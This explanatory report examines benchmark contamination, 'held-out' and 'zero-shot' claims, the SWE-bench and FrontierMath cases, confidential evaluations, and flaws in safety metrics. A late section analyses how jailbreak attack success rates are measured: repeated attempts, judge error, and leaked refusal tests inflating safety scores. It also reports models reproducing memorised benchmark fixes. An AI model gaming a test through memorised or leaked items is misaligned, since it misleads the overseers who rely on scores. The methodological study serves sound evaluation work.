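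Four later surveys asked similar questions. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies for a transparency index. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied part of the same index to 41 models with downloadable weights. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 23 model releases as part of a study of tests in many languages. Angulo and colleagues coded 38 system cards, benchmark papers and reports by outside evaluators.

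| Survey | What counted as disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 30 models, to September 2024 | Public training data, or overlap figures with a method | 9 passed |
| Wan and colleagues: 13 companies, 2025 | Overlap figures for every reported capability test, with a method | None passed |
| Islam and Zaman: 41 models, to August 2026 | The same, for pre-training data only | None passed |
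| Uppadhyay and colleagues: 23 releases, 2024–2026 | Any contamination analysis | 3 passed, all with downloadable weights |
| Angulo and colleagues: 38 documents | Whether test items were in the training data, for one score per document | 5% covered it fully, 21% at all |

The fall from nine to none does not mean that reporting got worse, because the two surveys applied different standards. Llama 3.1 passed in 2024 because Meta had described its search for shared runs of eight tokens and given results for its main benchmarks. Islam and Zaman failed the same report because some results were missing and Meta had not covered every capability test. Pythia, OLMo and Qwen2 also passed in the first survey and failed in the later one.

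None of the later surveys used the 2024 rule, so they can't show whether practice has improved since then. Most of the 14 open-source models in Islam and Zaman's sample would probably pass it, because their developers described the data well enough for outsiders to obtain it. But the sample contains no closed commercial models, and none of the eight closed releases in Uppadhyay and colleagues' audit came with contamination results. Some developers publish partial figures, as Nvidia did in October 2026 for its Nemotron 3.5 models. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* still called for routine decontamination reports.

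The surveys also differ in how reliably they coded the documents. For the transparency index, two people independently scored each company on each of 100 questions and agreed 89.4% of the time. Islam and Zaman had ChatGPT suggest scores, which both authors then checked one after the other, so the second check was not independent. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, the two coders gave the same answer about test items in the training data for 69% of documents, so the 5% and 21% are rough figures. An author who had not done any of the coding settled the disputed cases.

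Documents in that audit also often mentioned a topic without giving enough detail to be useful. The coders looked at the first capability score in each document, to capture typical practice rather than the best. For that score, 92% of the documents mentioned elicitation, but only 13% described it fully, including the test software, its version and the number of attempts. System cards disclosed less than benchmark papers or outside evaluations. Angulo and colleagues attribute this to limited space, since a system card may have to cover dozens of tests.

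Reports on tests for dangerous abilities have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about these tests for models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only four had given details of their biological or chemical tests. The institute's table covers items such as elicitation, human baselines and scoring, but not overlap between the tests and the training data. Researchers have also audited model reports against STREAM.

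### What benchmark papers define

A test score is also hard to interpret if the test's creators never explained what it was meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six major conferences between 2018 and 2024. A language model screened out irrelevant papers, then 29 specialists checked the rest and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Two reviewers coded the same paper in 46 cases, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52).

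The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability or behaviour they set out to measure. They considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers offered a widely accepted one. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, often targeted contested ideas such as "harmlessness". A contested definition is still much better than none, because readers can see which meaning the authors chose. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

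Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors test for contamination, hold back some items, and check whether their source material already appears in common training data. The last check matters for many benchmarks, since 42.6% of the papers reused data from earlier ones. Their main results do not include a count of how many papers had prepared for contamination.

Their checklist tells authors to "maintain a held-out set of task items" for "uncontaminated evaluation", but doesn't specify who the items should be held out from. An author could tick that box after keeping the items off the web but sending them to several developers' online services, which may store them.

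### What studies leave out or leave in a caption

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 255 papers that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Taking into account OpenAI's policy on using customers' data, it estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to the models in the first year after release. This does not show that OpenAI trained on all of the samples, but anyone who later called one of those benchmarks "unseen" would have needed to rule out that OpenAI had trained on it. The review also found unfair or missing comparisons with other models, and problems with reproducibility.

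Sometimes authors disclose an important detail where readers can easily miss it. *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) examined three studies of Hungarian language models. One study reported scores for the model Racka-4B on HuLU, a Hungarian benchmark. The scores came from the public validation split instead of the held-out test set used for the official leaderboard, but the study stated this only in the caption of the results table. Anyone who compared these scores with the leaderboard would be comparing results on different questions.

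The other two studies had different problems. ChatPULI's developers reported that they had included 7,344 HuLU prompts in the model's fine-tuning data, and they attributed part of its improvement to that exposure. The OTP models' developers built two of their own three benchmarks from text in the models' pre-training corpus and did not say whether they had excluded the test documents from training.

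Osváth and colleagues also reran some of the tests. On a group of translated benchmarks, the Racka study had reported average scores of 45.4 for Racka-4B and 45.3 for Qwen3-4B, the model on which Racka-4B is based. When Osváth and colleagues let both models reason before answering, Qwen3-4B scored nearly 16 points higher than Racka-4B. This shows how much test settings can matter, but it doesn't show the effect of using the validation split, because they did not rerun HuLU. They also have an interest in the comparison because their own research centre released ChatPULI, although they criticise that model too.

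### Testing "zero-shot" from the outside

If a developer doesn't disclose what a model saw in training, researchers can look for indirect signs. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, compared the dates when datasets were released with the dates when developers collected their training data. A model may have seen examples from a dataset that was already public when its training data was collected, but it should not have seen any from a dataset released later. They call a test zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task at any stage, including pre-training. This is far stricter than the usual definition, which requires only that the prompt contain no examples.

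They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to LLaMA and models derived from it, on 16 classification datasets. Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, 136 involved a dataset older than the model's training data and 56 a newer one. For each combination, they checked whether the model beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. Models beat this rule significantly more often on the older datasets, whether or not the prompt contained examples.

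One possible explanation is that the newer datasets were harder. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models. They also found that a conventional fine-tuned model's accuracy on the remaining datasets was unrelated to their release year. Another possible explanation is that the earliest models were weaker. They accounted for a disproportionate share of the 56 newer combinations, because few of the datasets were newer than the latest models' training data. This explanation is less likely because the difference was also significant when Li and Flanigan compared older and newer datasets within each model.

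Their direct search for examples gave more mixed results. They looked through the fine-tuning data of Alpaca, a model based on LLaMA, and found eight examples of SST-2, the film review task. Alpaca did 14.6% better than LLaMA on that task. However, it also did 24.2% better on CREPE, a dataset for which they had found no examples, so fine-tuning can evidently improve a score for reasons other than exposure to examples of the task.

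These models are now several generations old, so the finding that they rarely beat the simple rule on new datasets doesn't show what current models can do. The link between a dataset's age and contamination has support from newer models. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven recent models by comparing their responses to a dataset's original items and to nine paraphrases of them. They found signs of contamination in 67.9% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, an older dataset, and in 45.5% for MGSM, a set of maths problems. For three newer datasets, the figure was between zero and 1.7%. The older datasets are also better known, which could matter as much as their age, and the quality of the paraphrases varied between languages.

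A dataset's release date can suggest that a model had a chance to practise a task, but it can't show how much the model practised. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues addressed this more directly with their equal-practice experiments.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined the corresponding problem for image models in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often the concepts in common tests appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the "zero-shot" results of 34 models. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so each equal gain required several times as many examples. For instance, if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept added ten points, adding another ten would require going to 10,000.

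The pattern remained when they controlled for similarity between the training and test pictures, so leaked test pictures are unlikely to explain it. The pattern is still a correlation, and common concepts may be easier to recognise for other reasons. It is consistent with CLIP's poor result on handwritten digits, which hardly ever appeared in its training data. Someone using such a model to identify a rare plant would learn more from how many pictures of that plant it was trained on than from its average "zero-shot" score.

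### Whether secrecy matters more than vocabulary

The wording could be a minor issue, since developers keep their training data secret for reasons unrelated to terminology, and even a perfect definition of "uncontaminated" will not help a reader who can't see the data. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing what they trained on. Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade developers to use shared tools and benchmarks to measure overlap between training and test data. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted the protocol. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low adoption to a lack of incentives to be transparent.

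The incentives are real, but they don't explain why overlap figures are also missing for open models, whose developers have already given up the secrecy that is supposed to be the obstacle. IBM earned every point in the transparency index for disclosing how it built its model, including points for giving outsiders access to the training data and for describing the data well enough to reproduce. It still got no credit for reporting train-test overlap. None of the 14 open-source models in Islam and Zaman's survey got credit either. This is partly because the rule is strict, and one missing test is enough to fail.

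Developers can also publish overlap figures while keeping their training data secret, as OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba did for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. Readers had to trust the figures, but they could at least see which method had produced them.

Open data doesn't make a vague claim checkable. Suppose a developer releases all its training data and calls a benchmark "uncontaminated", and a researcher finds the first half of a test question in the data. As the earlier example showed, that question could be contaminated under GPT-3's rule and clean under PaLM's. The finding is useful, but the researcher can't say whether the developer's claim was false. If the developer had written that no test question shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, anyone could search the data to find out whether that was true.

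Outside researchers also get conflicting results when they use different methods. Earlier studies had judged all seven models they tested to be contaminated on Flores, a translation benchmark. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran a paraphrase test on a different set of models and flagged only 1.2% of model-language combinations. They think the methods probably measure different things, one overlapping text and the other higher scores from memorised items. Even with full access to the data, researchers could still disagree about whether Flores was "contaminated" until they agreed on what the word meant.

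When training data is secret, outsiders usually can't confirm even a precise claim about it, but they can sometimes prove it false. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some base models (models before any post-training) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Such output would refute a claim that the training data contained none of those questions. A developer who had only said "uncontaminated" could reply that they meant something narrower, such as that they had removed exact copies. A precise claim also gives a government institute with privileged access something definite to check.

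The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose would help readers tell the two problems apart. Anyone who enters "unknown" for contamination should also say whether the answer is impossible to verify, nobody checked, or the developer knows but won't say. An outside evaluator testing a closed model will often have to choose the first. A developer with full access to its own data usually can't, so it would have to admit that it either had not checked or was withholding the result. Across all eight topics in the audit, the coders found no information in 60% of cases, so readers currently often have to guess.

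For closed commercial models, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than loose wording, and only disclosure rules or trusted outside inspectors are likely to overcome it. Better wording would make both more useful, though it would not replace either. A developer can explain in one sentence what it means by "held-out" without revealing any training data.

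## Reported cases: benchmarks withdrawn, corrected or kept secret

A few well-documented problems were found when someone checked a description that readers had trusted. One case is enough to prove that a respected benchmark can leak, or that a developer can own most of the answers to a "held-out" test. It isn't enough to establish how common such problems are, because they are found mainly where someone can inspect the material. Researchers found the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's training data, for instance, because that data is public.

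### SWE-bench Verified as a measure of risk

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Its creators collected bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, along with the fixes that programmers wrote. The model gets the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether its code solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

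OpenAI used SWE-bench to help track whether its models could act autonomously, a risk category in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), many of the original tasks were unfair, so the scores made models look less capable than they were. One hidden test required a warning to be worded exactly as the project's programmers had agreed in a discussion the model couldn't read.

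To fix this, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each one, and discarded every task in which any reviewer saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified, released on August 13, 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set was somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed many impossible ones.

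OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings and warned that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks", which came from public code. Developers still routinely reported scores on the benchmark when they announced new models.

### What OpenAI found in February 2026

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5%, was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features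 that the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the best models had almost no room left to improve their scores. The true number of faulty tasks could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, which would include most of the tasks whose tests accept wrong answers.

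OpenAI first suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning referred to Django, a popular web framework, adding this setting in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. However, the model may have solved some of them by guessing.

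To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID and description, the human fix and the hidden tests.
2. It had 15 turns in which to get the other model to reveal what it knew, and could change its approach as it went.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task had come out.
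4. Where the judge saw strong contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It published one example for each model, but some examples are more convincing than others.

The Gemini example is the best. Given only a task's ID, the model produced the fix for a bug in how Django checks usernames, including the line numbers. It had very likely seen the fix before.

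Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the human-written fix only deleted those lines. They were in the code that every model receives during the test, and Claude could have learned them from any earlier copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact human fix. The model wrote the same two new lines but put them in the wrong place, where they could stop people from logging in with an email address. GPT-5.2 had labelled its answer "approximate, from memory", and the question already contained half of the condition in those lines.

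OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't say how much more likely, what share of the tasks had leaked, or how many points this added to any score. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that leakage occurred much better than the claim that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark. Unfair tests also lower a score while leakage raises it, so readers can't tell how far a score of 80% is from the correct value.

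### Whether the replacement held up

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Scale Labs, Scale's research site, reported that the best model at first solved only 23.3% of them, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. When OpenAI searched for leakage, it found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro, partly to "ground AI safety discussions" (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

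In July 2026, five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 broken. Most of the faults resembled those in Verified, but the reviewers also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

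By then the best model had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. According to the researcher's review, about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) had tests that were too lenient, which is not enough to explain all 56. The model passed the rest either by working out unstated requirements or by remembering them, and the score doesn't show which.

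Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged, in footnotes to their own results, signs of memorisation on Pro.

Newer benchmarks try to avoid both problems. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new tasks. For nearly half of them, the grader also has to classify sample solutions correctly, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones. Pigott released 24 tasks and withheld the other 76, which keeps them away from web crawlers. But testing closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra probably meant sending the withheld tasks through the developers' services. Outsiders also can't check those tasks for the kind of faults OpenAI found in Verified and Pro.

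### FrontierMath and the owner of the questions

The main question in the FrontierMath case was who the problems had been held out from. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. According to The Decoder, a LessWrong post then alleged that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known OpenAI was involved.

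Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

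In a reply under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It also said that OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" evaluation set, and that this matched its own understanding. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all.

OpenAI had the answers to most of the problems. "Held out" could still mean that the company had kept them out of the training data and, if its denial was accurate, had not used them to make decisions about the model. Outsiders had to take both claims on trust. "Unseen" also had a narrow meaning. The reply on LessWrong describes the holdout as "unseen-by-OpenAI", although OpenAI was going to receive those questions. Even without the answers, a company could pay mathematicians to solve the questions or train its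 model on similar problems.

The holdout was meant to provide an independent check. It contained 50 problems whose solutions the developer had never had, so a model trained on the solutions to the other problems should do much better on those than on the holdout. But a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points, so the holdout could reveal heavy training on the solutions but not a modest advantage. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout in January, so it could not have supported the score that OpenAI announced in December.

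The FrontierMath case shows that people who read "strongly held out" in December 2024 had no way of knowing that OpenAI owned the test. The evidence for this is very good because it comes from Epoch AI, which had to admit its own mistakes to provide it. The case is not evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or that the 25.2% score was too high.

### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

A developer who never receives the questions cannot train on them, even by accident. But an evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret normally needs a copy of the model, and companies rarely give those out. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this problem. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Google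 could not see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software managed the exchange, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the model's responses either.

AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

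*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange in which both sides send their material to a secure enclave. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, each side gets a signed fingerprint of the running software from the chip and checks that it matches what they agreed on. Each side must also approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, releases the results and shuts down.

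A double-blind clinical trial instead hides which patients were randomly assigned to a treatment and which to a placebo, both from the patients and from the staff who treat and assess them. If the staff knew, a doctor who hopes that the drug works might see improvement where there is none.

| | Double-blind clinical trial | Google DeepMind's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks information | Patients, and the staff who treat or assess them | The developer and the evaluator |
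| What they don't know | Which patients got the treatment | The developer: prompts and responses. The evaluator: the model's weights |
| What this prevents | Expectations that influence the results | Leaks of the test or the model |
| Whether the assessor knows what is under assessment | No | Yes |

The last row matters most because AVERI's staff graded the responses knowing that all of them came from Google's model. Graders who expected that model to be safe could have given it the benefit of the doubt, which blinding prevents in medicine. AVERI could have blinded its graders by mixing in responses from other models and removing the names before grading, but Trask and colleagues describe no such step.

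The secrecy was also less complete than the announcement suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against them, but in this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. They also say that AVERI could not inspect all the code, because removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The arrangement is still much safer than sending prompts to a developer's ordinary service, which receives them in readable form.

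On balance, a test in which each side keeps something secret from the other should be called something other than "double-blind", such as "mutually confidential". The announcement explains clearly what was hidden from whom, but people who see only "double-blind" in a headline will probably think of medicine and assume that the test was protected against biased grading. They may also assume that the model had not practised for it. New, secret prompts rule out copies in the training data, but AILuminate also has practice prompts, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on similar items can raise a score too.

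Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives a safety score. The pilot shows that two organisations can run a test this way, but not how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is. It also used a model small enough for a single graphics processor, while the largest models would need many working together. Trask and colleagues report that the time people spend on legal agreements and code review has replaced computing cost as the main obstacle.

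Secrecy on this scale makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI discovered the faults in the two coding benchmarks because its engineers could read the tasks, the tests and the human fixes. A developer that can't see the prompts or the responses can't point out an unfair question or a grading error, so readers have to trust the evaluator.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In response to the SWE-bench cases, Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this norm, anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what was done to limit leakage and how much uncertainty remains. They should also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

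Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it was vetted. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its 2026 audits without saying which tasks were faulty. Without that list, nobody else can recalculate a score on the sound tasks.

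The second score would be informative only if its publisher explained what "cleaner" means. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 80%, including 30 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. Without the faulty tasks, its score rises to 370 out of 418, or 88.5%. If a search for leakage then flags 118 of the remaining tasks, and the model had solved 115 of those, its score on the other 300 is 255, or 85%. All three figures are correct, so a developer who could choose between them would have an incentive to report 88.5%.

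Audits are also expensive. The original review of SWE-bench took about 5,100 individual assessments by professional programmers, and the later review of Pro took more than 1,400. A large AI company can afford that, but many of the university groups that create benchmarks can't. A strict rule might leave the field with fewer tests, or with tests that only developers can pay to check.

Publishing the trail can also damage the benchmark. A list of the function names that hidden tests expect would give future models part of the answer. For private tests, the owner might have to show the details to a trusted outsider and publish only that person's verdict, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for sensitive parts of model reports.

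The history of SWE-bench Verified gives another reason not to expect too much from disclosure. In 2024 OpenAI published its review method, the share of tasks it had removed, the reviewers' individual ratings and a warning about contamination, which is a large part of what Ganhotra asks for. Yet three reviewers had looked at each of the 82 tasks that later turned out to be faulty, and none had flagged a serious problem. The release did not include a test for leakage in particular models, which OpenAI would have had to repeat for every new model. The set of tasks can also change after release. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI could validate on its own computers.

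## The same terms in safety evaluations

Leaked questions tend to make a model look more dangerous on a test of knowledge but safer on a test of behaviour, while weak elicitation makes it look less capable than it is. A few invented figures show how these errors can change a developer's conclusion.

### Which way the error goes

Suppose a developer has 200 questions about work with dangerous viruses and will rule out a serious risk if a model scores below 50%. The model can answer 45% of questions like these. However, 40 of the 200 were in its training data, and it gets all of those right. It also gets 72 of the other 160 right, so it scores 112 out of 200, or 56%. The leaked questions therefore stop the developer from ruling out the risk.

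This is usually the safer mistake, but it has drawbacks. The developer may add filters that hinder legitimate biologists. And if the inflated score becomes the baseline for the next model, as in the earlier example from the EU's Code of Practice, it can hide a real increase in ability.

A leaked refusal test has the opposite effect. Suppose a test contains 500 harmful requests, and the developer trained the model to refuse 300 of them. The model refuses all 300 and 160 of the remaining 200, so its published refusal rate is 92%. On new requests the rate would be 80%, so the model would comply with 20% of them instead of the 8% that readers would expect. Honesty tests can fail in the same way. A model may have learned to admit that it doesn't know the answers to the test's questions but still invent answers to others.

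Now suppose none of the virology questions leaked. With a bare prompt and one attempt, a model answers 80 of the 200 correctly, or 40%, and the developer rules out the risk. A user who adds worked examples and lets the model consult the literature gets 116 correct answers, or 58%. The developer accurately describes its test as "zero-shot", but the people it is worried about would give the model all the help they could.

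When a developer announces a model's abilities, a good zero-shot score is more impressive because the test is harder. But a developer claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability hopes for a low score, which a zero-shot test makes easier to get. Readers should therefore be more sceptical of the term "zero-shot" in a safety claim.

A test can also have both leaked questions and weak elicitation. The errors then partly cancel out, so a reader who corrects for only one may end up further from the truth.

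### One test name, two conclusions

A change in the answer format can matter as much as a leak. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI's report on o3 gave results for a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

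Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this work than o1, while SecureBio's results show a clear gain. A reader of either could have cited the Virology Capabilities Test by name and quoted the figures correctly.

The harder format magnifies differences because a single mistake makes the whole question count as wrong. Suppose every question had five statements, and a model judged each one independently. A model that was right about 81% of the statements would get 35% of the questions fully right, while one that was right about 85% would get 44%. A nine-point gap on the test could therefore come from a four-point gap in accuracy on individual statements. The harder format is good at detecting progress, but the size of the gap isn't comparable with a gap on a test in another format.

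The paper suggests that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which better models stop scoring higher. That is possible, although 59% would be a surprisingly low ceiling. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

OpenAI did state which format it used. But its report came out before SecureBio's recommendation, so few readers could have known that the choice would matter. Under STREAM, the checklist for model reports, developers should point out departures from a benchmark's standard method, but they can do so only once a standard method exists.

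Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no scores for human experts. The paper added published expert scores, and in that comparison the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken the harder version and the model the easier one. This difference would tend to make the model look closer to expert level, and so more dangerous, than it would in a fair comparison.

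### What an attack success rate estimates

Developers also test how well a model resists people trying to make it misbehave. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain forbidden behaviour that a judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare rates that measure different things.

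Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but researchers use them to estimate what would happen to patients in general. Nobody would accept a comparison between two-year survival on the new treatment and three-year survival on the old one, however large the trial was. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of attacks on AI models make similar comparisons.

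To say what an attack success rate estimates, researchers need to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they are interested in, what the attacker knows and can do, and how they combine repeated attempts. The name is misleading because the figure is often the share of harmful requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded, rather than the share of individual attacks that worked.

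If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The table shows how quickly this grows.

| Attempts per request | 1% chance per attempt | 5% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

A developer could truthfully report either 5% or 92% for the same model. The lower figure is more relevant to the risk from someone who tries once and gives up, and the higher one to the risk from a persistent attacker whom nobody blocks. Comparing one developer's 5% with another's 92% can therefore mislead readers.

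Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this fault. A study reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one, both on the same model. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the established one had only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the new method was better, though it may have been.

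The average success rate for single attempts isn't enough to calculate the success rate for repeated attempts. For each of 49 configurations of two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% in most configurations, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts varied a lot.

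Suppose that in one configuration, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. In another configuration, every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt. The success rate after one attempt is again 20%, but after 49 attempts nearly all the requests will have succeeded at least once. A reader therefore needs the results for each request to convert one kind of rate into the other.

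Unequal numbers of attempts can also make a sophisticated method look more effective than it is. A large study gave 17 methods about 50 attempts per request, but tried the unaltered requests only once as a baseline. For one Llama 2 model, the baseline success rate was 31%, and the best of the 17 methods reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts each, under different settings, the baseline rose to 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best method's real advantage was probably much smaller than the original baseline suggested.

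### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Most studies use a program or another language model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two models that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, yet it measures 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it correctly labels 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second. The second model looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its answers as successes, whether or not they are.

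If researchers know *t* and *f* for each model, they can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. For the second model, that gives (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. To estimate *t* and *f*, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues write that studies of attacks rarely do this.

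The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one cited study, a judge based on fixed rules measured a success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT measured 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

The requests may also be less harmful than their label suggests. The large study with the 17 methods used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests about political activities and judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Answering an acceptable question isn't a safety failure, so these rates made the models look less safe than they were.

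This criticism applies when someone uses rates from attack testing to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard has worked. It does not apply to attack testing meant to find examples of harmful answers, because one such answer proves that the model can give it, whatever the rate.

### Attempts, scenarios and fallback models

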